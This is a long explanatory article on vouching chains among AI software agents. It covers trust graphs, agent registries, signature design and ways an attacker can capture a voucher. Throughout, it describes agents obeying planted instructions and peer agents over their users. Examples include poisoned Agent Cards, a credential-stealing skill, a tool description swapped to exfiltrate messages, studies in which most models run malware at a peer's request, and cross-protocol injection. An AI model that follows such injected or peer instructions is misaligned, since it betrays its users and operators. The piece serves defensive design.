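# Vouching chains among software agents and their security risks

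## What a vouching chain is and why agents use one

A vouching chain is a sequence of endorsements that lets a software agent gain acceptance among parties that have never checked it. An agent they already accept endorses the newcomer, which can then endorse others. These agents are programs, most now built on large language models, that plan tasks, call tools and delegate work to other agents. People have long vouched for one another in similar ways, by writing letters of introduction, acting as guarantors and, on computers, signing each other's cryptographic keys. Most of the theory comes from those older settings and does not always apply to programs that anyone can copy quickly.

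An agent needs others to vouch for an agent it has no history with and that belongs to a different owner. Within one company, an administrator can keep a list of approved agents, but across companies there may be no such list and nobody with the authority to keep one. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, that the owners of agents in an open network need not share an identity provider, an authorisation policy or a reputation system. Agents come and go, and they advertise capabilities that a customer may have no way to verify. Mistakes can also spread, because one agent's output can become the next one's instruction or its reason for making a payment.

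Designers of peer-to-peer networks met the same cold start years ago, and one of their formulas shows why endorsements matter most at the beginning. In ARRep, a scheme that Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2022), in *Survey on social reputation mechanisms*, describe, a peer scores a stranger like this:

score = α × direct experience + (1 − α) × recommendations

The weight α is the number of past dealings divided by a threshold, capped at 1. With a threshold of ten, three dealings give α = 0.3. With no dealings, α = 0, so the score depends entirely on what others report. ARRep's designers had file-sharing peers in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for two AI agents meeting for the first time.

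### A chain of three agents

Take a marketplace whose operator has checked one agent, A, by hand. The operator is the root: a party that everyone in the marketplace trusts directly, without any vouch, and from which all chains start. The root vouches for A. Later A vouches for B, and B vouches for C:

root → A → B → C

A vouch is a recorded statement by one agent that others should trust a second agent, either for a stated purpose or in general. The first agent is the voucher and the second is the vouchee. If a root vouches for A, A vouches for B, and B vouches for C, then B is A's vouchee and C's voucher. Depth is the number of vouches between the root and an agent, so A is at depth 1 and C is at depth 3. Breadth is the number of agents that one voucher has vouched for. B's breadth is one, and would rise to three if B also vouched for D and E. The root has never checked C and relies only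 on an earlier check of A, two steps away from C.

If an attacker takes control of B, perhaps by planting instructions in a web page that B reads, B becomes a compromised intermediary, meaning an accepted agent in the middle of a chain whose actions an attacker controls or can steer. A's vouch for B remains on record, but it is now an attack edge, which is a vouch from an honest agent to an identity that the attacker controls. The attacker can then use B to bring in Sybil identities, which are many identities that one attacker creates to pass as separate agents. Werthenbach and Pouwelse trace the weakness to reputation mechanisms that cannot tell an original from its copies. This is a problem for software agents because their copies can be identical.

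The same survey represents such networks as a trust graph, in which an arrow runs from each party to those it trusts and a number on the arrow shows how much (in the survey's example, B rates C at 0.8). A trust metric is a rule that computes from the whole graph which agents to accept. The crudest one accepts any agent connected to the root by a path of vouches. Under that rule, B can get C accepted just by vouching for it, and can do the same for a thousand copies of C. The marketplace's trust surface is the set of agents whose compromise would give an attacker trust or the power to admit others. It began as A alone, the only agent the operator agreed to, and now includes every agent on every path.

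### Identity, delegation, reputation and vouching

Designers of agent systems often treat four separate questions as one: which key this is, what the agent may do, how it has behaved, and who answers for it. MolTrust, a trust service for AI agents that went live in March 2026, handles the first three separately. Kroehl (2026) gives the company's own account of the service in *Trust Without Trusting*.

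The first question is about identity. Each agent on MolTrust holds a decentralised identifier, a name bound to a cryptographic key, and proves that the name belongs to it by signing with the key. This shows that today's agent holds the same key as yesterday's, but not who runs it or whether someone has swapped the model behind it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) requires a proper agent identity to bind together the operator, the endpoint, the model or software version, the wallet authority, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. This would be more useful than a key alone, though the last three items concern delegation and reputation rather than identity.

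Delegation means giving another agent permission to act. Kroehl provides a sample credential for a shopping agent, which sets precise limits on what the agent may do but doesn't show whether it is honest. The agent may place orders with one shop but may not access the shop's administration pages. It may make up to twenty requests an hour, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Zurich time. The permission expires after three months, and the agent may not pass it on.

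For reputation, MolTrust has both parties sign a record of each interaction, and a registry turns the accumulated records into a trust score. The shopping agent's credential rules out any counterparty with a score below 60. A newcomer that starts below 60, however good it is, cannot deal with the shopping agent and so cannot raise its score that way.

Vouching gets around that obstacle by having an established party answer for a newcomer that has no record yet. In a sponsorship scheme from Microsoft, an established agent backs another at some risk to itself. Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch does something similar for human contributors to open-source projects. Werthenbach and Pouwelse make a similar distinction for people and peers between ordinary reputation, which rests on a party's own work, and vouching, which ties one party's reputation to another's.

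None of the four answers determines the others. An agent may have a valid key, broad permissions and a clean record on small jobs, but no one responsible for it. The most harmful confusion is probably between delegation and vouching. If A gives B a credential to fetch some prices, an agent further along the chain may take the credential as evidence that A has checked B, when A may simply have picked the cheapest entry in a directory.

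### What an agent can look up today

An agent that meets an unfamiliar agent can already consult two kinds of record, but neither shows who takes responsibility for that agent. The more widely known kind is the Agent Card in the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format that agents from different vendors use to find one another and exchange work. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, describes the card as a small file that covers who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Under the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* guidance, client agents read the card to decide whether a remote agent suits a task. But the remote agent's operator writes the card, so a client that relies on it alone is trusting the operator's description of its own agent.

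The card may not even be the seller's. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes two known attacks. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address to which clients send their work. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, which the client then feeds into its own language model. Version 1.0 of the protocol specifies how to sign a card and check the signature, so a client that checks will detect any change made after signing. The client also learns which key signed the card. In Ghumare's example, the key used for checking is hosted on the agent's own domain, so a swindler with a domain could also pass the check. Ghumare says that after verifying the signature, the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. The protocol has no standard registry to help with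 that decision, only a fixed address for cards and a suggestion to query curated catalogues. A curated catalogue is in effect a set of vouches at depth 1, if its curator checks the entries.

The other kind of record is Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for agent registries on public blockchains. Its contracts have been live on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). The standard defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a token that points to a registration file, which the owner fills in. The Reputation Registry takes feedback from clients, with a score from 0 to 100 in the published text. Everything else in the feedback, including proof of payment, is optional. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

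None of this establishes that an entry is accurate. According to Ethereum's own security notes, Sybil attacks can still inflate the reputation of fake agents, and the cryptography cannot guarantee that advertised capabilities work or are harmless. Feedback also attaches to the agent's token, which the owner can transfer, so a buyer can acquire a good record along with the token.

Experience since launch supports the warnings. *AgentValve* summarises measurements showing that feedback records rarely included even declared evidence of an interaction, and that manipulating a score cost very little. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Mafrur and Khusumanegara report many registrations but little operational substance, with the richer evidence concentrated in a small subset of agents. The Validation Registry, which might have corrected for this, was barely used in the first half of 2026. In April, *A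 dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left it out because it held too little to study, and in June, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reported no main-network deployment of it on the chains the study covered.

ERC-8004 offers a partial remedy by letting a client request an agent's average score from only the reviewers it chooses, which excludes the Sybils. But a client new to a market has no basis for choosing reviewers unless a party it already trusts can recommend some, who may in turn recommend others. These recommendations form a vouching chain, which ERC-8004 leaves for others to build.

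### The Moltbook proposal

One call for such chains came from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open framework for personal assistants. Users extend these assistants with skills, which are packages of instructions and code, many of them from a public library then called ClawdHub. On 30 January an agent posted a warning that skills were reaching other agents unsigned. The best source for the post is *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reproduces its main passages word for word.

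A scan by another agent, Rufio, prompted the post. Rufio had checked all 286 skills in the library with YARA rules, which search files for patterns typical of malware, and had found a malicious one posing as a weather skill. It read the file in which an agent keeps its secrets and sent the contents to an outside website. The poster asked for signed skills, a provenance chain for every skill, a manifest of the permissions each skill needs, and community audits. The provenance chain would name who wrote the skill, who audited it and who vouches for it. The poster called it an isnad chain, after the lists of narrators that Islamic scholars use to judge reports about the Prophet, and gave the principle as "a saying is only as trustworthy as its chain of transmission".

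Dube and colleagues print the post as an example of how agents write, and did not set out to check the scan. BornAgainBeardy (2026), in *Moltbook Weekly*, a blog written by an agent, identifies the poster as eudaemon_0, and The AI Times' *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library* (2026) adds that the library removed the skill. Neither includes the scan's output, so the figure of one in 286 still rests on the post. There is much better evidence for the wider problem of malicious skills. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Koi Security's count of 341 malicious skills and a Bitdefender estimate, from early February, that about 17% of the skills it analysed carried malicious code. Compared with those numbers, Rufio's scan either missed many malicious skills or took place just before their number rose sharply.

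Dube and colleagues inspected the software behind most Moltbook agents and found that identity files, standing instructions and whatever else is in an agent's context largely determine what it posts. The post therefore also shouldn't be read as agents discovering the need for vouching by themselves, and the idea has to be judged on its merits.

The replies were divided on the merits. BornAgainBeardy reports that one group preferred ERC-8004, with an agent called Claudy_AI arguing that 847 undisputed transactions over six months were better evidence than vouches from three agents. That is fair for an established seller, provided that the transactions are real, but it doesn't help a newcomer. A second group wanted to start from a few trusted auditors and let trust spread outward, which amounts to roots and chains. Moltbook's official account wanted permission manifests first, and it had the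 better argument in this case. A weather skill has no good reason to read a secrets file, so a user who sees that request in the manifest can spot the problem without trusting anyone, as long as the manifest is accurate or the system enforces it. Manifests help less when a skill has good reason to read secrets, as an email skill does, because the user still has to ask who looked at the code.

The vouchees in this proposal are skills, which cannot vouch for anything, so a chain ends when it reaches one. Agents can vouch for others, so a chain can continue through them. Unit 42 notes that installing a malicious skill gives it complete control over the agent's identity, which would include the power to sign vouches in the agent's name. One bad voucher can therefore admit many agents, since each is accepted on the word of the agent before it and may vouch for more. Removing a voucher can also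 cut off many honest agents further down the chain, who may lose their only path to the root.

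## Deciding what a vouch asserts and who must sign it

In the marketplace example, the root trusts A, A trusts B, and B trusts C, but it does not follow that the root should trust C. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007), an introduction written with people and online markets in mind, shows why. Suppose Alice trusts Bob to babysit, and Bob trusts Eric to repair his car. That gives Alice no reason to trust Eric with her child. It also gives her little reason to trust him with her car, since she may not know whether Bob can choose a good mechanic.

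Programmers who sign each other's keys run into the same problem. In *Six degrees of separation*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, neilbrown (2025) trusts one person about food, another about music and a third as a judge of character, and thinks trust could be passed along in at most one of those cases. That is presumably the judge of character, because only that person's skill is assessing other people.

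### Doing a job and judging who can do it

Jøsang calls trust in someone's ability to do a task "functional trust", and trust in their ability to recommend others for it "referral trust". A chain is valid only if its last link is functional and every earlier link is referral. The last link's purpose must also fall within the purpose of every earlier link.

Suppose C wants to book hotels for the marketplace's customers. The root must trust A's judgement of booking agents, A must trust B's judgement of them, and B must trust C to make bookings. If the root has only tested A's own bookings, the chain fails at its first link. An AI agent could easily be good at booking but bad at judging other booking agents, because booking a room means following a procedure, while vetting a stranger requires doubting how the stranger describes itself. The chain also fails if B vouches for C as a payment agent,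 because nobody asked B to judge payment agents.

OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting and signing email and software, has long kept the two apart. In its terms a certificate is a public key together with the names and signatures attached to it. Sequoia PGP's *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2022) defines a certification as a signature that ties a certificate to a name. A separate signature tells the user's software to accept certifications that the certificate's holder makes for others, which makes the holder a "trusted introducer". So I can be sure that a key is Bob's without letting Bob introduce anyone. (Sequoia PGP calls the second signature a delegation, although it concerns trust in someone's judgement and not permission to act.)

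*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies Promise Theory, a 2004 framework for analysing systems of independent agents, to today's AI agents. The framework's basic rule is that no agent can make a promise on another's behalf. When B vouches for C, it therefore can't promise that C will behave well. It can report what it checked and when, and make promises about its own conduct, such as withdrawing the vouch if C fails.

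Burgess also warns that intermediaries are unreliable relays. If A vouches for C only because B did, the root receives two vouches, but only one agent has checked C. Jøsang's remedy is to base recommendations on first-hand experience and pass on other people's unaltered. For agents, this means giving whoever has to decide the original signed vouches rather than the last agent's summary of them.

### Putting a number on a chain

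Suppose that each of three vouches has a 0.9 chance of being sound. The chance that all three are sound depends on how their failures are related, and designers can choose between three rules:

- Product: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729
- Weakest link: the lowest of the three, 0.9
- Sum of failures: 1 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.7

The product is correct if the failures are independent. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, uses it for AI agents that pass work down a line. With an illustrative accuracy of 85% each, three agents give a correct final answer only about 61% of the time. Mittal also warns that independence is an idealisation, since agents with similar training data tend to fail on the same inputs.

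Shared failures make a single chain more reliable than the product of its vouchers' reliabilities. If one malicious web page fools either all three vouchers or none of them, the chain is sound 90% of the time, the same as its weakest link. Failures that never coincide make the chain less reliable than the product. If an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing each of the three vouchers, and stops after capturing one because one is enough, the chain is sound 70% of the time. However the failures are related, the chain's reliability is at least one minus the sum of the vouchers' failure probabilities and at most the reliability of its weakest link.

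| Rule | Three links of 0.9 | Ten links of 0.9 | Exact when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.73 | 0.35 | Failures are independent |
| Weakest link | 0.90 | 0.90 | Failures all happen together |
| Sum of failures | 0.70 | 0 | No two failures happen together |

The ten-link column shows how each rule can mislead. The weakest-link rule ignores length, so a chain of ten looks as good as a single vouch. The sum-of-failures rule gives zero, which is a correct lower bound but useless as an estimate. Only the product rule depends on an assumption nobody has checked, though its result looks the most reasonable. For deciding whether to admit an agent, the sum-of-failures rule is probably the best default, because its lower bound holds however an attacker arranges the failures. It favours short chains with strong links. Three links of 0.99, for example, still give at least 0.97.

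Correlated errors do far more damage when several vouchers vouch for an agent in parallel. Two independent vouchers that are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong about the same agent 1% of the time. If both run the same model with the same weakness, that rate could rise to 10%, in which case the second vouch adds nothing.

A single number also hides the difference between evidence against C and a lack of evidence about it. Subjective logic, which Jøsang developed, splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) gives its rule for passing an opinion along. If x is A's opinion of B as a judge and y is B's opinion of C, then A's derived opinion of C is:

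belief = x(belief) × y(belief)

disbelief = x(belief) × y(disbelief)

uncertainty = x(disbelief) + x(uncertainty) + x(belief) × y(uncertainty)

Three links that each have belief 0.9 and disbelief 0.1 combine to give belief 0.729, disbelief 0.081 and uncertainty 0.19. The combined belief is the product of the three links' beliefs. Most of the rest is uncertainty, because a bad judge's recommendation is no evidence either way.

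Jøsang turns this into one expected value by multiplying the uncertainty by the fraction of unknown agents that are honest, then adding the result to the belief. If half of unknown agents are honest, the chain's expected value is 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.19, or about 0.82. If an attacker has filled the market with copies, so that only one in a hundred unknown agents is honest, it falls to 0.73.

### Grades instead of numbers

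All of these formulas need a number for each link, and to justify a number like 0.9, someone would have to follow up many of the voucher's past vouchees. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) avoids false precision by using grades instead. It takes this method from the hadith scholars whose chains of narrators inspired the Moltbook post, and applies it to AI systems that compile knowledge from documents. The links in these chains are web scrapers, language models and human contributors, and they pass along factual claims.

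Each transmitter gets a grade of reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected for each subject. A chain takes the grade of its worst member. A gap in the record caps the chain at weak, and a new model version does not inherit its predecessor's grade. A second chain can raise the grade if it shares no transmitter with the first and at least one of the supporting chains meets a minimum standard. Raja also asks whether each transmitter makes honest mistakes and whether someone can make it lie. The second question matters more for a voucher, which could have a good record on ordinary tasks and still be made to lie.

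Raja tested the method on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. Simulated chains ran through four transmitters that corrupted 1%, 2%, 15% and 18% of the claims they handled. The system quarantined all 4,057 claims in the evaluation set that had passed through a rejected transmitter. This shows that the software works, but the rule guarantees that result once the transmitters are graded correctly.

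Getting the grades right was harder. From audits alone, the system graded three of the four transmitters correctly but never graded the worst one. Raja attributes this to the transmitter appearing too rarely in the calibration data, which seems inconsistent with a set-up that assigned scrapers to claims uniformly at random. Because an ungraded transmitter leaves a chain in the middle tier, the system treated the worst transmitter, at 18%, better than the one at 15%, which it had identified and rejected.

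A vouching scheme that copied this rule would reward attackers for starting afresh, since a new identity would outrank one with a known bad record. Agents without a grade should not be allowed to vouch. Raja's system was also very cautious. With its reference content checker, it could serve at most 4.8% of claims in the main comparison, none of them corrupted. Raja excludes colluding agents, so the test does not show how the method would perform in a hostile market.

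### What a signature proves

As with a signed Agent Card, a valid signature on a vouch shows only which key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the signer was behaving well or which model was running. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes how a compromised agent with a valid certificate can run a different model, sign the output and pass every cryptographic check. An agent that follows planted instructions can also put a valid signature on a bad vouch, even if its model hasn't changed.

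Zhou proposes rerunning the declared model on the recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. If a substitute model passes n such tests, we can be 99% confident that it differs noticeably from the declared model on at most a fraction 1 − 0.01^(1/n) of similar prompts. The limit is about 9% after 50 tests and 2.3% after 200.

The guarantee covers only prompts like the ones in the test, so a substitute model that misbehaves only on a rare trigger will usually pass. It also depends on models giving repeatable answers. Among the nine models Zhou compared, the average match between repeated runs ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. A hijacked agent running its proper model also passes, because the rerun includes the malicious instructions and produces the same bad output.

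Zhou also argues that verifiability is a property of the whole chain. Suppose three agents process a document in turn and nobody can verify the first. Rerunning the second shows that it handled its input faithfully, but that input came from the first agent and may be wrong. The same is true of the third agent and any after it. Zhou advises keeping the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain, or inserting a checkpoint, such as a human reviewer, after an agent that nobody can verify.

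This applies only partly to vouching chains. C does not process B's output as the second agent processes the first's, so anyone who tests C directly learns something about C, whatever B is like. But nobody can determine afterward whether B examined C before vouching. If the root cannot verify that, it has to test C itself, which restarts the chain at depth 1.

Some processors can run code in a sealed area that even the machine's operator cannot read or change, and can issue a signed report, called an attestation, of which code is running there. An attestation gives stronger evidence of which code is running than a rerun does, but it does not show that the code behaved well. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, survey the technology for AI agents and find that attestation mostly works between two parties, with one verifier checking one sealed area. If A has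 checked B's attestation and B has checked C's, whether a user can rely on C depends on what each attestation claims and on whether B had authority to attest on anyone's behalf. No current hardware natively supports extending trust from B to C in this way. Forough and colleagues count this among the more basic open problems in the area, with no complete method yet proposed for combining the claims and keeping them fresh and revocable along the chain.

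### Why the voucher must sign

Many systems that record chains of agents ask only the newcomer to sign, not the agent vouching for it. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (August 2026) tested what happens when someone steals the newcomer's key. Their paper is about delegation, in which a parent agent hands work to a child. In their setup, the signing keys belong to the companies that host the agents.

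In the simplest design Liu and Yu compared, the child signs a record that contains a hash of the parent's record, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a public document. A thief with the child's key can pick any well-known parent, compute the fingerprint and sign a record that passes every check, without the supposed parent's knowledge. A second design, which uses fingerprints of the whole chain so far, fails in the same way. In the third, parent and child must both sign the same record whenever they belong to different companies, so the thief would also need the parent's key. Liu and Yu prove that the attack always works against the first two designs and has a negligible chance of working against the third, given standard assumptions about the cryptography.

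For vouching, a link that only the vouchee has signed is like a reference that the applicant wrote. Requiring both signatures also added little time in a small live test with 30 tasks per design. Tasks took 813 milliseconds on average with both signatures and 771 with no evidence, and the language model accounted for most of that time. However, the parent has to be online, and the link fails if the parent refuses or takes too long. That should matter less for vouches, which agents issue far less often than they hand out tasks.

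A second signature gives no protection if the attacker holds both keys. It also doesn't help if the attacker hijacks the voucher, A, because A can then ask for a signature on a vouch for B, and the company hosting A may well supply it. Liu and Yu also assume a controlled list of admitted companies, and state that their design doesn't protect an open network where attackers can register themselves. A vouching scheme could replace the list by accepting only keys that a valid chain connects to the root, but its security would then depend on the quality of the vouchers.

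### Why the vouchee must sign too

In OpenPGP, by contrast, only the voucher signed. Anyone could sign anyone's certificate, and public keyservers would attach the signature and copy it around the world. Gillmor (April 2019) warned in *Abuse-Resistant OpenPGP Keystores* that strangers could add certifications with any content to any certificate until it became too unwieldy to distribute.

Within three months someone did this to Gillmor, flooding his certificate and that of Robert J. Hansen, another member of the OpenPGP community, with tens of thousands of signatures. One certificate ended up with nearly 150,000, according to Decipher's *OpenPGP Certificate Attack Worries Experts*, and GnuPG, a widely used OpenPGP program, would essentially stop working when it tried to import either of them. INCIBE's *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* (2019), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute,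 traces the damage to the design of the format, which set no limit on the number of signatures, and of the keyservers, which replicated everything in a way that made deletion impossible.

The attacker did not break any cryptography or need anyone's trust. The signatures were worthless as vouches, but the victims' contacts still had to download and process them. Software agents would be at least as vulnerable, since an attacker can create thousands of signing identities and agents may fetch one another's records automatically.

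Gillmor's own account, also called *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, recommends a new keyserver that doesn't distribute other people's signatures. This stops the flood, but it also stops people from finding genuine vouches there. *First-Party Approved Third-Party Certifications in OpenPGP* (Gillmor, 2024) later proposes a middle course, in which the certificate's owner approves signatures made by others. For agents, the equivalent is a directory that attaches a vouch to C's record only after C has countersigned it. The directory has to enforce this rule because nobody can stop a stranger from signing a statement about C.

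Consent also prevents impersonation. In OpenPGP, a person can have a main key and several subkeys for particular jobs. *OpenPGP Certificate Grammar* (Gallagher and Gillmor, 2026) describes an attacker who attaches a victim's signing subkey to the attacker's own certificate. Someone checking who signed the victim's message may then find the attacker's certificate and conclude that the attacker wrote the message. OpenPGP blocks this by also requiring a signature from the subkey, which shows that its owner agreed to the link.

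The vouchee's consent should be required only for vouches in its favour. If C also had to consent to complaints about it, or to B withdrawing its vouch, a dishonest C would refuse.

### The fields of a vouch

A vouch needs to record its purpose, evidence, expiry and any right to vouch onward, and to carry both signatures. Here is how B's vouch for C might look:

| Field | Example entry | Problem if it is missing |
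|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Booking hotels | Others use the vouch for payments |
| Evidence | 200 test bookings on 3 March, 194 correct, transcript attached, model version 3.2 | Nobody can tell a real check from a favour |
| Expiry | 30 days, or at the next model change | The vouch outlives the agent that B tested |
| Right to vouch onward | None | C can admit others on B's word |
| Signatures | B and C, over all the fields | Forged or unwanted vouches |

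Several of these fields are decades old. *OpenPGP* (Wouters, 2024), the current standard, has fields for a signature's expiry, for making someone a trusted introducer, and for a text pattern that restricts what an introducer may cover. Sequoia PGP's *Web of Trust* gives the example of an institution whose certifications count only for addresses at its own mail domain. The institution can still sign other names, but the user's software ignores those signatures. The same principle suits agents. A limit on a vouch's purpose works better when the party relying on the vouch enforces it, because the voucher may have been hijacked.

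OpenPGP has a poorer record on evidence. Signers could mark how carefully they had checked someone's identity, but one level meant "some casual verification", which nobody ever defined. Gallagher and Gillmor now propose to retire that level and have software treat such signatures from third parties as generic ones. The evidence field in an agent's vouch should therefore state what the voucher did, not how confident it is. Mittal suggests naming the test, its date and the number of samples, and ideally including a transcript that others can reproduce. Anyone who repeats the test could then discover invented results. Mittal also wants a change of model to cancel earlier evidence, which makes sense because that evidence came from testing the old model. Expiry dates limit the damage when nobody announces the change, and can sometimes replace revocation.

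An agent that receives a vouch should not be able to vouch for others unless the voucher grants that right, which requires separate evidence. The 194 correct bookings show that C can book hotels, but not that it can spot a bad booking agent. To judge that, B would have to check how well other agents performed after C assessed them. If B grants the right, the vouch must also limit how many further links can follow.

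Both signatures should cover all the fields together, along with a record-type label and a number unique to that vouch. Liu and Yu's two-signature records work this way. If C signed only its own name, an attacker could take its signature from the hotel vouch and attach it to one for payments.

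## Estimating how easily a voucher can be captured

A correctly signed vouch is worthless if an attacker has captured the voucher, meaning the attacker can get it to endorse an identity the attacker chooses. The attacker needs nothing else from the agent, so a captured B could keep booking hotels normally.

The designer of a vouching scheme needs a rough figure for p, the chance that an attacker captures a given voucher in a given period. Experiments on language-model agents help estimate p, but they measure how often agents obey each other or give way in an argument, which is not quite the same as vouching.

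### Six routes to a bad vouch

| Route | How the attacker gets the vouch | Sign it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Signs vouches without the agent | Vouches that do not appear in the agent's own log |
| Hidden instructions | Plants text in something the agent reads | An unplanned vouch soon after the agent read outside content |
| Persuasion by a peer | Argues for the newcomer through another agent | Evidence that repeats a peer's claims, with no test behind it |
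| Bought vouch | Pays the voucher's owner | A burst of vouches for unrelated agents, or a visible payment |
| Betrayal after good behaviour | Runs an honest agent until it gains the right to vouch | Almost none before the first bad vouch |
| Change of model or owner | Buys the agent, or swaps what runs behind its key | A new model version, address or wallet while old vouches stand |

The signs in the table are inferences from how each route works, and an attacker can hide some of them. For example, an agent that stores a planted note containing hidden instructions could issue the bad vouch weeks later, when nothing in its recent reading looks suspicious. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, one of them through poisoned memory.

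These routes can also combine. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside software. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the protocol's July 2026 revision moved security enforcement from the protocol to developers and their endpoints. If a planted prompt can lead to a stolen credential, an attack that began with hidden instructions may leave only the signs of a stolen key.

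An attacker can get a vouch without a technical attack by buying one from the owner of a respectable agent. The price will probably be low as long as the owner loses nothing by giving a bad vouch.

Changes after approval are easy to miss because the approval was once justified. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs, a security company. A tool server offered a harmless "random fact of the day", then changed its description. The new text made the user's assistant misuse a WhatsApp tool the user had already approved and send the user's message history to an attacker. A vouch that remains valid after an agent's model changes has the same weakness.

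### Agents that obey other agents

One alarming statistic is that 82% of language models will carry out a malicious command when another agent asks them to. It comes from the first version of a study by Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, which tested 17 models. A later version tests 18, and its figures are higher for all three kinds of attack:

| How the malicious command arrived | First version, 17 models | Later version, 18 models |
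|---|---|---|
| Directly in the prompt | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Hidden in a document the agent retrieved | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| As a request from a peer agent | 82.4% | 100% |

The peer test used two agents. The first answered a user's questions from a collection of documents, one of which contained hidden instructions. It had no tool for running commands, so it passed the request to a second agent that had one. The attack counted as successful if malware ran on the test machine. Whenever the malware ran, the user still received a correct answer to their question and had no reason to suspect anything.

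The later version counts a model as vulnerable if a single trial succeeds, out of as many as 18 (six prompts with up to three runs each). This standard is harsh, because over 18 independent trials, a model that complied only one time in five would still be counted as vulnerable 98% of the time. The standard probably makes little difference to the peer test, though, because the most effective of the six prompts had a success rate of 100%.

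A more important difference is that the second agent's only job was to carry out other agents' instructions. Its system prompt contained little beyond an instruction to work efficiently and securely, whereas a voucher's prompt would presumably include instructions to turn bad applicants away. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

A follow-up test is more useful to a designer. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool that could only test a network connection. In the peer set-up, the second agent picked out the address it needed and ignored the rest of the request, so the attack failed on all three. With a tool whose options allowed other programs to run, the attack again worked on all three. They call the underlying flaw "capability implies permission". An agent that can sign any vouch may well sign one because a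 peer asked. It would be safer to give it a signing tool that accepts only a completed test report, and to have separate software check the report before the key is used.

### Requests that cross from one protocol to another

The same problem can arise where two protocols meet. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from October, describes security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin's work on systems that use MCP for tools and another protocol, such as A2A, for messages between agents. A malicious instruction enters one component, which passes it on as an ordinary work request. Because the request comes from a trusted source, the next component may check it less strictly than outside input.

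Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting". *Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, is probably the original account. It describes three scenarios: an attacker moves from MCP to A2A by exploiting implicit trust, moves from A2A to MCP by impersonating an agent, or plants text in one protocol that changes behaviour in the other. Its abstract gives no success rates, so it supports the claim that such attacks are possible but not any estimate of how often they work.

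One of the flaws in Antipov's report is supported by firmer evidence. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) credits Mohiuddin with finding it and rates its severity 8 out of 10. A malicious prompt could make Google's tool server contact internal addresses it should never have reached. The flaw shows that a misled agent can do more damage than its operator expects, but it lay in how the server handled redirects, so it has little bearing on whether agents trust one another too easily.

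Antipov concludes that developers should treat messages from other agents as untrusted input and require separate authorisation for sensitive actions. Signing a vouch should count as a sensitive action, even when the request comes from an agent that the voucher once vouched for.

### Agents that give way in an argument

A peer can also capture a voucher without giving it orders, by talking it into a good opinion of the newcomer. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied this kind of influence with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a formula that social scientists developed for groups of people. In each round of a discussion, an agent's opinion becomes a mixture of three things:

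new opinion = γ × first opinion + (1 − γ) × α × current opinion + (1 − γ) × (1 − α) × peers' opinions

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness, the weight it gives to its opinion from before the discussion. A fraction α of the remaining weight goes to its current opinion, and the rest goes to its peers' opinions. The peers' opinions are combined in a weighted average, where w is the attacker's share of the agent's attention. With γ = 1/3 and α = 1/2, the agent's initial opinion, its current opinion and its peers' combined opinion count equally.

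The attacker in this model never changes its mind. If the other agents have no stubbornness at all (γ = 0), they all end up agreeing with it, however little attention they pay it. If they have some, the attacker gets only a share of the group's final average opinion. That share depends on how strongly peers pull on each agent by the time the discussion settles:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

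It also depends on who can talk to whom. In a group of N agents, including the attacker, the attacker's share is:

- at the centre of a star, where the others hear only the centre: 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N
- in a fully connected group: 1/N + wψ(N − 1) / (N(1 − ψ(1 − w)))
- at the edge of a star: 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / (N(1 − ψ²(1 − w)))

For six agents with ψ = 0.5 and w = 0.2, the shares are 58%, 31% and 23%. The first formula doesn't contain w because agents at the edge have no other agent to listen to. Adding honest agents does little against an attacker at the centre, because the attacker's share never falls below ψ. In the other two positions, the attacker's share falls towards zero as the group grows, provided that agents divide their attention equally.

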